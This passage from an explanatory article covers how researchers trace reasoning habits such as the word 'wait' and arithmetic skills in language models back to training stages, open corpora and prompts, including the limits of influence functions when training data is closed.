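Researchers can find out when a model picked up a habit, without finding the source documents, by comparing versions of the model saved at several points in training. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before rechecking a step. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the word appeared about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the first stage of pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage with more specialised data that included reasoning traces.

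In 17 of 18 models that rarely wrote "wait" before reinforcement learning, the word stayed rare afterward, even though accuracy typically rose much higher. This is evidence against the common view that reinforcement learning produces the habit, and it suggests that the word and the ability to solve problems can have different origins. Kou and colleagues compared training stages, not individual documents, and a model can recheck its work without writing "wait".

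Open data also lets researchers check whether a model has seen a question's subject. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 on facts from its training text and on events after its release. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered 80% to 83% of the questions about the training text and about 44% of those about later events. Part of the gap arises because the researchers dropped questions about later events if any of three OLMo models had answered an open-ended version correctly.

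A question's absence from the pretraining text is less informative about skills, because a model that has never seen "Is 7,854 divisible by 11?" may have learned the digit test from hundreds of other numbers.

### When the training data is closed

Many developers of open-weight models keep the training data private. An outsider can use the weights to calculate g(y) for a reasoning step, but without the documents they can't calculate g(d) to compare it with, or count or search for phrases in the corpus. Ruis and colleagues could do their study because several of them worked at Cohere, and outsiders can't repeat it on the same data.

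An outsider can search the public web instead. Finding a page that explains the digit test shows that the information was available, but not that the developer included the page in the training data. Failing to find one shows even less, since developers may also use licensed or synthetic text. An outsider can also study an open model, but its training data and abilities may differ from those of the model under audit.

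Ruis and colleagues estimate that, even with access to the pretraining data, ranking all the documents for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) found influence functions impractical at its model's scale and instead retrieves training text with a similar meaning to the output. This can find paraphrases that OLMoTrace would miss, but the matches are still only corroboration, not evidence that the retrieved text caused the output.

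The choice of open models has improved. In 2025, Li and colleagues knew of only two model families with fully open and searchable pretraining data, OLMo and Pythia, and Pythia solved fewer than 5% of GSM8K problems. *Olmo 3* (2025) introduced a 32-billion-parameter model that writes long reasoning traces, and its training data is released with it. The paper also lists Marin and Apertus as fully open releases. For most commercial models, an auditor still needs the developer's cooperation to search the pretraining data.

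### A match in the corpus and a skill in the prompt

Even if researchers could search all the training data, finding the digit test there wouldn't rule out that the model used the same test from its prompt. That depends on what happened when the model wrote the step, which the training data doesn't record.

In STIM's experiments, the prompts for the arithmetic tasks contained eight worked examples of the kind of reasoning the model then used. A high score could mean that a number was a familiar continuation, but it couldn't show whether the model took the method from the examples or from pretraining.

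An influence function includes the prompt in its calculation, but its score doesn't separate a skill supplied in the prompt from one recalled from pretraining. A pretraining page about the digit test could make "4 − 5 + 8 − 7 = 0" more probable because the model learned the test from it, or because the page helped the model follow the description in the prompt. Either effect would give the page a positive score.

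A researcher could calculate the influence of such pages on the same written step with and without the digit test in the prompt. If their influence fell sharply with the test in the prompt, the step would seem to depend less on what those pages taught. If it stayed the same, the pages would still matter, but the model might need them to follow the prompt. To find out, the researcher could train a second model without those pages and see whether it can still use the written test.
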